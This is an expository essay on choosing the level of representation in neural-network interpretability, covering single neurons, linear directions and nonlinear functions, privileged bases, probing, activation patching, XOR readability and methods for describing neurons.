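# Choosing the level of representation in interpretability: neurons, linear directions and nonlinear functions

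## Background: activations, neurons, directions and nonlinear functions

Interpretability is the study of what information a trained neural network's internal activity carries and how that activity produces the output. The activity is a very large collection of numbers. To claim that a network represents a concept, such as the grammatical number of a subject, researchers must first decide which functions of those numbers count as a representation. They can look at single numbers, weighted sums of many numbers, or any function of the numbers. These are levels of representation, and the same network can appear to represent a concept at one level but not at another. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) sort the field by the unit each study analyses in their survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, and complain that researchers often leave that unit undefined.

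### Where the activations are

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token position, it keeps a vector of d numbers, called the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. A standard layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately. Each block reads the stream, computes a vector of length d and adds it to the stream. After any layer, the stream therefore equals the token's initial embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full sum.

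The MLP block works in two steps:

a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

output = W₂a + b₂

Here x is the vector that the block reads from the stream. The matrix W₁ expands it into a list typically 1.5 to 4 times as long, according to Mueller and colleagues. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each entry separately. In the original transformer, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The entries of a are the block's hidden units, and W₂ maps them back to d numbers. Many newer models use a gated version, which multiplies the result by a second linear projection of x, again one entry at a time.

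An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network computes at one site (a layer, component and token position) while processing an input. The most important sites here are the residual stream, the MLP hidden units after the nonlinearity, and the MLP output. The phrase "MLP activations" is ambiguous because it can mean either of the last two. The MLP output has d entries and is in the same space as the residual stream, while the hidden units are in a different space.

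The word "neuron" is also ambiguous. Mueller and colleagues use it for any single coordinate of any activation vector. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, mostly reserve it for coordinates that the architecture makes special, which include MLP hidden units but not coordinates of the residual stream. The broad usage is fine as long as the writer says whether a neuron is a hidden unit of an MLP block or a coordinate of the residual stream.

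### Three nested levels

Write an activation vector as h = (h₁, …, hₙ). At the level of neurons, an analysis may use only the individual values hᵢ. At the linear level it may use a direction, meaning a fixed vector w in the same space, and project the activation onto it:

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The weights stay the same for every input, and only the activations vary. Several directions span a linear subspace, which is the set of all their weighted sums. An analysis can project onto this subspace when one number is not enough. At the nonlinear level, an analysis can use any function of the activation vector h, such as the product of two coordinates, the vector's length, an angle within some plane, or the output of a second small network.

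Each level contains the one before it. Neuron i is the projection onto the direction with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, and a projection is a linear function. The containment is strict, as a small example shows. Suppose the activation vector has two coordinates and four inputs produce (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

- If a concept is present in (1, 1) and (1, −1) only, the first neuron is enough to detect it.
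- If it is present in (1, 1) only, neither neuron suffices, but the projection onto the direction (1, 1) equals 2 for that input and at most 0 for the others.
- If it is present whenever the two coordinates share a sign, every projection fails. Any direction gives (1, 1) and (−1, −1) opposite values, and does the same to the other pair, so no threshold can separate the pairs. The product h₁h₂ separates them at once.

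Success at a wider level therefore doesn't show whether a narrower level would also work. For example, a nonlinear function that recovers a concept is not evidence that a linear direction also recovers it.

The levels also differ in how researchers search them. A researcher can test n neurons one by one, but testing all 2ⁿ − 1 sets of them is infeasible for realistic n. There are infinitely many directions. Mueller and colleagues point out that finding one generally requires learning the weights w with an extra module, and that these weights are not part of the original network. The module may then pick up a pattern that the network never uses. This risk is greater for more flexible functions.

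### Why the hidden units have special axes and the residual stream mostly does not

The architecture gives some guidance on where to look for features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a basis (a coordinate system) privileged when something about the architecture singles out its axes, so that features have a reason to line up with them. The MLP nonlinearity does this. For example, ReLU maps the vector (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the axes along which ReLU acts, so although the hidden units can be reordered without changing the function, a general rotation changes it even if the surrounding weights are adjusted to compensate.

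This holds well beyond ReLU. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that, in two or more dimensions, a fixed function applied entry by entry can commute with every rotation only if it is linear. The paper states the result for optimisers' update rules, but the algebra is the same for activation functions. A privileged basis encourages features to align with individual hidden units but does not guarantee that they will. It is therefore sensible to ask what a hidden unit responds to, though there may be no clean answer.

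Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream, because the blocks read from it and write to it through full matrices. Let Q be a rotation (strictly, any orthogonal matrix, so that QᵀQ is the identity). If we replace x with Qx, W₁ with W₁Qᵀ, W₂ with QW₂ and the bias b₂ with Qb₂, the block computes W₁QᵀQx = W₁x before the nonlinearity, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows in a short derivation. Every hidden unit therefore keeps its value, and the block's output is rotated by Q, as is the stream it is added to.

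*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) proves this for a whole transformer. Applying one rotation consistently to the embeddings, every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, and the output head does not change the network's predictions. The proof requires the normalisation between blocks to be RMSNorm, which rescales a vector according to its length, and a rotation doesn't change that length. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction with equal entries everywhere. The paper shows how to fold that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, after which the theorem applies.

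Two networks can therefore have the same outputs and hidden-unit values on every input but completely different residual coordinates. A statement about residual coordinate 412 may be true of one network and false of the other, but a statement about a direction in the residual stream holds for both if we rotate the direction along with everything else.

However, Tim Dettmers found that in large trained transformers a few residual coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. It also tested for the effect more generally using kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features lie in random directions,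 residual coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3, the Gaussian value. The measured values were far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when the same activations were expressed in a random basis.

They then tested whether the model needs its special axes. Rotating the weights of a trained model changed its loss by less than the variation between random seeds. Models trained with fixed random rotations inserted between the residual stream and the blocks performed as well as the baseline, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of about 3. The remaining possible cause of the special axes was Adam, the usual optimiser, which rescales each weight's update using a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Squaring each entry does not commute with rotation, so Adam's updates depend on the coordinate system even where the network's function does not.

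Elhage, Lasenby and Olah blamed Adam only tentatively, but later experiments have strengthened the case. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models with different optimisers and measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with the related RMSProp and about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD also produced the worst language model, so that comparison alone leaves some doubt. Their modified optimiser, OrthoAdam, provides stronger evidence. It keeps Adam's running averages in a rotated basis, and it removed the outliers without reducing performance. A LessWrong post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, also found no privileged residual basis in a 12-million-parameter model after replacing Adam with SGD.

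Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the text, since the same ones stand out whatever the input. Although this is a hypothesis, a very large residual coordinate is poor evidence of a concept, and directions are a more natural starting point in the residual stream than individual coordinates.

### Mixed neurons, and the tools for testing them

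A privileged basis would be most useful if each hidden unit responded to one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues imagine a neuron that is sensitive to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that changing the neuron's value affect the network's behaviour for each concept. We would expect coordinates in the residual stream to mix features, since there is little reason for features to align with the axes there, but the mixing in MLP hidden units needs an explanation.

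The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others seem slightly active too. This does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the networks represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

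Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and co-authors in which polysemantic neurons arise even though there are no more features than neurons, so finding polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition.

To find out whether activations carry a concept, researchers often train a probe, a small model that predicts the concept from the activation vector. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations, so its weights define a direction. A nonlinear probe might be a small MLP. Both kinds give correlational evidence, because a probe can succeed by using information that doesn't affect the network's output.

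Interventions address that weakness. Ablation removes the information in a neuron, direction or larger component by setting its value to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on a randomly drawn input. Zero is the crudest choice, because a neuron's usual value may be far from zero and the network may then be in a state it never normally reaches. Activation patching instead replaces the component's value with its value on a chosen second input. To study subject-verb agreement, for example, one runs the network on "The key", replaces one component's value with its value on "The keys", and measures how much the difference between the probabilities of "is" and "are" changes. Mueller and colleagues call this change the component's indirect effect. They warn that ablation is less specific than patching, because removing a neuron that detects the word "dog" may well lower the probability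 of "is" without revealing anything about how the network handles agreement.

### How the unit of study has changed

Interpretability research began by studying single units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, whose 1986 paper popularised backpropagation, inspected every activation and weight of their small networks. Mueller and colleagues describe this as arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers continued to extract rules from individual units into the early 2000s. In 1986, Hinton and others also discussed the idea that a network might spread a concept over many units, but this mattered less while networks were small enough to inspect by hand.

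Large pretrained models ended that. In 2013 Mikolov and co-authors found that word vectors support arithmetic: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen", which suggests that gender is represented by a direction rather than a single coordinate. Over the following years, probes trained on whole layers became the standard tool. But in 2020 Vig and co-authors went back to individual neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block), this time measuring the indirect effect of each.

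Around 2023, researchers turned to directions that nobody had specified in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained model that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called latents. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge applied the method to a one-layer transformer, and by mid-2024 other groups had extracted latents from models with billions of parameters. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples, though someone still has to work out what each latent responds to.

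Some structures in activation space can't be described as a list of separate directions. Engels and co-authors found that language models represent the days of the week as a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, and Csordás and co-authors found features that networks encode in a vector's length, regardless of its direction. Barez and colleagues define a feature more broadly, as a geometric structure in activation space that may be a direction or a curved surface. However, Mueller and colleagues report that most causal work still uses linear representations as its units, and that nonlinear ones have yet to be studied extensively.

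## Stating a claim so that it names its level

Two researchers can disagree about whether a model represents X and both be right, because "represents" has several meanings. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes three that are common in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. In the loosest, an internal state represents X if it carries information about X, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Many researchers also require the information to be useful for some goal or to be in a usable format. Under the format requirement, the retina's output doesn't represent which object a person sees, because a linear decoder can't identify the object until the brain has processed the signal further. The strictest meaning requires the system to actually use the information.

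A claim that someone else can check has four parts:

- the site (layer, component and token position)
- the class of functions that the researcher allowed: single coordinates, linear projections or nonlinear functions
- whether the researcher read the concept from the activation, or changed the activation and measured the effect
- the inputs on which the researcher tested it

### Two bits in two neurons

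Suppose a residual stream has only two coordinates. At some site, the first coordinate (neuron 1) holds a bit *a*, and the second (neuron 2) holds a bit *b*. Thresholding neuron 1 at 0.5 recovers *a* on all four possible inputs.

Now rotate the residual stream by 45 degrees and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. The network's outputs stay the same, but its two neurons now hold

n₁ = (a − b)/√2 and n₂ = (a + b)/√2

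| a | b | n₁ | n₂ | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |

The best threshold on either neuron now predicts a correctly on 3 of 4 inputs. No other function of a single neuron can do better, because each neuron has the same value for two inputs that differ in a. But the projection (n₁ + n₂)/√2 equals a exactly on all 4 inputs. So "neuron 1 represents a" is true only of the first network, while "some direction at this site gives a" is true of both.

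The last column, a XOR b, is 1 when the bits differ. Detecting this is the same problem as detecting whether two coordinates share a sign, which no projection could do in the earlier example. A linear threshold can classify at most 3 of the 4 cases correctly, for example by detecting whether at least one bit is 1. The nonlinear function a + b − 2ab classifies all 4 correctly.

Whether a neuron represents a feature also depends on the rule used to turn its activation into an answer. In the rotated network, 2n₁² equals a XOR b, so XOR can be read from neuron 1 if any function of its activation is allowed, but not if only a threshold is. Linear probes normally use a threshold, and by that standard XOR is not linearly readable here.

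The activations in this network contain the information needed to determine XOR, since they encode a and b, but XOR is not linearly readable from them. We can't tell from this site alone whether the network uses XOR, because that depends on what the later layers do. For example, an MLP block with two ReLU hidden units could compute XOR as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) and write the result along a separate direction. A linear probe for XOR would then fail before the block and succeed after it.

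### XOR in trained networks

Something similar happens in a real transformer. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained two-layer models to predict a row of binary cells in which each new value is the XOR of a cell and its two neighbours. In models that had fully learned the rule, a linear probe for the XOR was at chance after the first layer and reached 98.4% accuracy after the second. A claim that the XOR is linearly decodable in "the model" could therefore be true or false, depending on the layer.

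A linear probe can read the XOR of two features from a large language model even when that XOR seems useless. Marks (2024) found this while trying to show the opposite in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. The inputs were statements about the locations of cities and their negations, half beginning with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Linear probes on the residual stream of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, at layer 14 on the final full stop, were perfect or nearly perfect at detecting XORs such as "begins with Alice XOR contains a negation". In the post, "linearly represents" means only that an accurate linear probe exists, though Marks would normally reserve the phrase for a direction that the model uses.

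This doesn't contradict the two-bit example, because LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 residual coordinates. A commenter on the post pointed out that if a network places the four combinations of two bits in a plane, a linear threshold can read at most 14 of the 16 Boolean functions. A third dimension removes this limit. If the network also stores c = ab along a separate direction, XOR is a + b − 2c, which is linear. *Compressed Computation* (2025) offers a similar explanation based on a toy network, where the circuitry that computes one Boolean function makes the others readable as a by-product. Reading XOR takes larger weights, however, with the largest in the toy network about 13, compared with 4 for reading a single input bit.

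Another commenter tried a similar test on a different model and got over 90% accuracy for each feature but at most 75% for their XOR. This is weak evidence that the model represents XOR, since detecting only OR would also give 75% accuracy when the four combinations are equally common.

These experiments also show why a claim should name its inputs. Suppose b is always 0 in a probe's training data. Then a and a XOR b are equal on every example, and a probe trained to find a may learn a mixture of the two directions. Marks points out that if both directions vary equally, their contributions cancel when b becomes 1 and accuracy drops to 50%. Actual probes do better. A truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked on the "Bob" statements, though transfer from plain statements to negated ones was worse. *Compressed Computation* suggests that probes do better because training usually penalises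 large weights, which favours the direction for a over the one for XOR.

More flexible functions have the same problem. Gray hid one of the eight possible three-cell patterns from all direct supervision. Flipping any single bit of a pattern flips its XOR, so the hidden pattern's nearest neighbours all have the opposite label. A random forest, which is a nonlinear classifier built from many decision trees, received the same inputs and supervision as the transformer. It scored 100% on the visible patterns and at most 0.4% on the hidden one. Its accuracy on the visible patterns alone would have suggested that it had found the rule.

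### Three hypotheses about how networks store information

A researcher who picks a class of functions is making an assumption about how the network stores information. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out three such assumptions:

- The privileged bases hypothesis holds that neurons form the basis in which a network encodes information. Different variables should then occupy separate sets of neurons.
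- The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces.
- The nonlinear representation hypothesis holds that information may lie in arbitrary nonlinear subspaces, such as curved surfaces.

In the two-bit example, bit a fits the neuron hypothesis before the rotation and only the linear-direction hypothesis after it. XOR needs the nonlinear-function hypothesis in both cases. Testing the hypotheses for one concept at one site is therefore more useful than asking which of them is true of neural networks in general.

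Sutter and colleagues describe most of the evidence for privileged bases as indirect, because it consists of unusually large values in particular coordinates. In the residual stream, these values seem to come largely from the Adam optimiser. Some evidence is direct, such as Karpathy's 2015 finding that a single neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information. The linear hypothesis has the largest literature, including most work on probing and on erasing concepts. But networks compute nonlinear functions, so what they store need not all be linear, and several studies have found concepts that are not. The nonlinear hypothesis is the least likely of the three to be wrong, but it excludes very little. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, arbitrary alignment maps can match any network to any algorithm.

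*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two assumptions that the linear hypothesis combines. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of vectors, one for each feature present. Linear accessibility means that a projection can recover each feature. The vector that represents a feature can differ from the one that recovers it. Suppose the network adds (1, 0) to the activation when a text is about cats and (1, 1) when it is happy. Projecting onto (1, 0) mixes the two features, but projecting onto (1, −1) recovers exactly "cat" and onto (0, 1) exactly "happy". "The cat direction" could therefore mean either (1, 0) or (1, −1), so a claim about it is incomplete unless the writer specifies which.

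Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the unit of analysis as a hypothesis and testing it against neighbouring levels. For example, after finding a selective neuron, a researcher can check whether the rest of the population also carries the information. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still decode task variables from the population after excluding the neurons that are individually selective for them. Single neurons may still be the right unit in other cases. Hu and colleagues also cite Bau and co-authors, who found interpretable units in artificial networks and changed the networks' behaviour by manipulating them.

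### What "feature" means and what evidence a claim needs

The word "feature" often leaves the level unclear. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list four things that interpretability researchers call a feature: an individual neuron, a linear direction, an entry in an SAE's dictionary and a component of a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour). They define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, and treat whether it means anything to a human as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues expect more of a feature, namely that strengthening or suppressing it will change the behaviour associated with its concept. The same direction could therefore be a feature under one definition but not the other.

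Joshi and colleagues want authors to state their estimand, intervention class and equivalence class. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the accuracy of a linear probe or the change in output after an edit. The intervention class is the set of changes to the network that the claim covers. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. If many directions predict sentiment with 95% accuracy, for instance, the evidence supports the whole set and doesn't identify any one of them as "the sentiment direction".

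They then match claims to evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has separate rungs for association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their running example is refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request.

An association study labels prompts by whether the model refused and tests whether a layer's activation predicts the label. If it does, refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activation and the output.

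An intervention study replaces the activation with a chosen value and measures how often the model refuses. A change in the refusal rate shows that intervening at this site affects refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

A counterfactual claim concerns a single case. For example, a researcher might claim that a particular change to the activation would have made the model refuse one prompt on which a jailbreak worked. This claim applies to that forward pass and may not generalise. Joshi and colleagues think most counterfactual claims in the field rest on interventional evidence, since ordinary activation patching doesn't include a causal model of what to hold fixed. The gap between interventional and counterfactual claims is arguably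 smaller for networks than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation replaced, while nobody can give the same patient both treatments. It remains uncertain whether the replacement changed only refusal.

The difference between decoding a quantity and changing behaviour by intervening on it is easier to demonstrate. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied a transformer trained on an arithmetic task and found that linear probes could recover the intermediate steps of a plausible algorithm, with an R² of 0.96 for some of them. But probes could also recover some of these quantities to a substantial degree from the untrained network, which could not have learned to use them. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a direction in Google's Gemma model that indicated whether an earlier gain or loss was realised or only on paper. The direction also distinguished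 the two on new prompts, but adding it to the activations did not reliably change the model's choices about risk.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) goes further by breaking down a single probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study ranked SAE latents by their alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating latents that ranked high in both changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that ranked high only in alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. Only some of the information the probe picked up was therefore information that the model used.

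In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half the claims, as worded, could suggest more than the method had shown. Language models did most of the annotation and agreed moderately with one another. The result also depends on reading "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims, though many authors use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable". Joshi and colleagues accept this and attribute the figure to unsettled vocabulary, not unreliable findings. But a reader who doesn't know which meaning an author intended still can't tell what the experiment showed.

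### Do features have to be the network's own units?

Some researchers hope that features are the variables of the algorithm a network really runs, like the variables a decompiler recovers from a program. Others doubt that a unique set of such variables exists. We can describe the two-bit network, for example, with two variables, a and b, or with four, one for each combination of bits. Both descriptions fit all four inputs and differ only outside them. If we double the value of a, for instance, the four-variable description makes no prediction. It may still be better for testing the network's behaviour case by case.

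Labelling a feature with a human concept involves another choice. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a feature that matches the label "honesty" on a set of contrasting texts. If the honest texts are also the formal ones, "formality" fits equally well, and telling the two labels apart requires texts that are honest but not formal, or formal but not honest. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, is sceptical that individual units represent human concepts. He discusses two alternatives. Networks may represent only conditional probabilities, or they may learn human concepts but store them across the whole network.

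One response is to ask whether features are useful instead of whether they are real. Joshi and colleagues attribute this view to Nanda and co-authors, who in 2025 proposed judging interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test and fail elsewhere. They cite SAE-based probes that failed when the data changed. But they don't insist on a single true set of variables. In their view, what a researcher can discover depends on the available interactions, just as a magnetised iron filing looks like any other until someone brings a magnet near it.

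The analyst thus partly chooses the variables, but does not choose the result they give. For example, anyone who tests for XOR in the two-bit network using only linear thresholds will classify at most 3 of the 4 inputs correctly.

### One vague claim, rewritten

The table restates the claim "the model represents sentiment" in versions that name their level, using invented numbers. In each version, the inputs are 2,000 film reviews that the researcher did not use for training, and the site is layer 12 at the final token. The researcher measures the effect of a change by how the model completes "Overall, the film was".

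| Level | Reading the concept | Changing the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A threshold on hidden unit 310 of the MLP block separates positive from negative reviews with 74% accuracy. | Setting this hidden unit to its average value on positive reviews raises the share of positive completions from 50% to 55%. |
| Linear direction | A linear probe on the residual stream separates them with 92% accuracy. | Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream raises the share of positive completions from 50% to 80%. |
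| Nonlinear function | A probe with one hidden layer, trained on the same residual activations, reaches 96%. | A trained invertible network maps the residual activation to new coordinates. Replacing one block of these with its value from a second review, then mapping back, makes the completion match the second review's sentiment in 90% of pairs. |

None of these sentences implies any of the others. For instance, the linear probe's weights need not be the vector that works best for changing the output.

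Negative claims need the same detail. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 72 combinations of 12 tasks and 6 models, using increasingly powerful decoders on the residual stream. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate activation, succeeded in 61 combinations. The tuned lens, which adds a learned correction, succeeded in one more, and a small MLP probe in another five. No decoder succeeded in the remaining five, even though adding a vector to the activations could steer the model towards the task. If the study had used only the logit lens, 11 combinations would have counted as "not decodable" instead of 5.

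## Analysing single neurons

A researcher who analyses a neuron wants to know which inputs activate it and how it affects the network's output. These questions need different experiments.

### The procedure

The first step is to choose the site. In a transformer, the MLP hidden units are the natural choice, because the nonlinearity gives them a privileged basis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest set of neurons that preserved the model's choice of verb when all the others at the same kind of site were set to their average values. The sets of MLP hidden units were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP output coordinates. With a better way of ranking neurons, they were as small as the sets of SAE latents. In a convolutional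 image network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, researchers usually treat each filter as one neuron. Its activation is a map over the image, which they can average into a single number.

The next step is to run the network on a broad dataset, record the neuron's activation on every input, and set some inputs aside for scoring. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) use 70% of their images to find a description, 10% for tuning and 20% for the final test.

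The next step is to look at inputs from the whole range of activations, not only those at the top. Oikarinen and Weng divide the range from zero to the neuron's maximum into eight equal intervals and plot which kinds of image fall into each.

The fourth step is to write a description. In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated this by showing GPT-4 the text excerpts that activated a neuron most and asking what they had in common. One phrase is often too little for a polysemantic neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to split a first explanation into separate meanings, then revises each one according to how well it predicts the neuron's activations. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as

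activation ≈ w₁ × P(dog) + w₂ × P(snow)

where P is the probability that the image shows the concept. A researcher who already has a concept in mind can work the other way round, by training a probe that may read only one neuron and seeing which neuron does best. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe how Gurnee and co-authors used such probes to find single neurons in language models that respond to Python code.

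The next step is to score the description on the inputs that were kept back. The choice of score can change which description looks best. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If raters see only the three pictures that activate the neuron, "animal" fits all of them and gets a perfect score. If they instead check whether pictures that fit the description activate the neuron, "dog" gets a perfect score, although it misses the cat. A better measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. It gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

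Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by taking a correct description and either deleting half of its labels at random or adding an equal number of false ones. A usable score should fall in both cases. Only five reliably fell: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Plain accuracy failed because most neurons are inactive most of the time. If a neuron responds to one input in a thousand, a description that never applies is 99.9% accurate.

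Correlation also failed when half the test inputs came from the neuron's highest activations, which is how OpenAI had scored GPT-4's explanations. By that measure, more than 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's roughly 300,000 MLP hidden units had high-scoring explanations, a small minority, according to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023). In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) then applied a stricter test, checking whether neurons activated on all the texts that fitted their explanations and on no others. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates.

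The last step is to change the neuron's activation. Feucht and Bau describe experiments on image networks. Setting one "snow" unit to zero in a scene classifier reduced its accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. In a network that generates pictures of churches, switching off 20 "tree" units removed more than half of the tree pixels. Switching on "door" units added doors only where a door made sense, and not in the sky. A neuron's effect therefore depends on activity in the rest of the network, so it is worth testing an intervention in several contexts. When Huang and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 XL's neurons, explanations of those neurons had little or no success in predicting the causal effects.

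### Are neurons better than random directions?

This procedure assumes that individual neurons are worth describing. Researchers disputed this in the 2010s, using image classifiers that are now mainly of historical interest.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the held-out images that most activated individual units, and those with the largest projections onto random directions. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit, both for handwritten digits and for AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs. For example, they might all be digits with a round stroke in the same place. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lay in the space of activations rather than in individual units. However, they judged the images by eye and did not compute an interpretability score.

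Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a count. They assembled images in which people had marked the regions showing each of 1,197 concepts, including objects, materials and colours. For each unit, they took the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and computed their intersection over union (IoU) with the marked regions for each concept. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. When they applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced the number by less.

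The rotation destroyed no information, because the next layer could undo it and produce the same outputs. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions, the count should have stayed about the same. A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant fall in both of the networks it tested. An IoU of 0.04 is a lenient threshold for calling something a detector, but the same threshold applied before and after the rotation.

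The two results are compatible, because Szegedy and colleagues used an easier test. A direction's top images can resemble each other without matching any concept on a fixed list. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that such resemblances are easy to find in text. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a neuron, 82% of the equivalent sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets chosen at random. BERT, a language model from Google, places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to have something in common.

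The neurons in the BERT experiment were coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP hidden units, so it is less surprising that they looked no more meaningful than random directions. A researcher who claims that a particular neuron is special should therefore run the same analysis on random directions at the same site in the model.

### How neuron descriptions fail

Some descriptions of a unit are accurate only at high activations. Oikarinen and Weng found a unit in ResNet-50, an image classifier, that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs at lower ones. Methods that used only the images with the highest activations missed the dogs. To measure how much such methods leave out, Oikarinen and Weng set each unit to zero and recorded the effect on the network's accuracy and loss for every image in a large test set. The 100 images that activated a unit most, or 0.2% of the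 total, accounted for only 1.5% of its effect on average. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Each top image therefore matters more than a typical one, but there are too few of them to explain most of what the unit does. A description that fails in this way predicts the top activations well but does badly on a random sample.

A neuron's description can change with the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, these asked what a song means. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, some described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Across four datasets, the neurons in the study had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Each dataset occupied its own region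 of BERT's activation space, so the top sentences came from a different region each time. Repeating the analysis on a second, unrelated dataset is the simplest way to catch this problem.

A third problem is that a concept may be spread over many neurons, so an accurate description of one neuron covers only part of it. InceptionV1, another image classifier, contains a family of neurons that detect curves. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, cite earlier work showing that the angle of the curve explains the activations of the group as a whole. By analysing all the neurons in the network's first layer together, they also recovered seven attributes they had expected to find, including the angle and spacing of edges. It can be a sign that a concept is spread out if a probe performs poorly with one neuron but much better with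 ten or twenty, or if ablating one neuron has little effect while ablating a group has a large one. The ablation result can also occur when several neurons do the same job.

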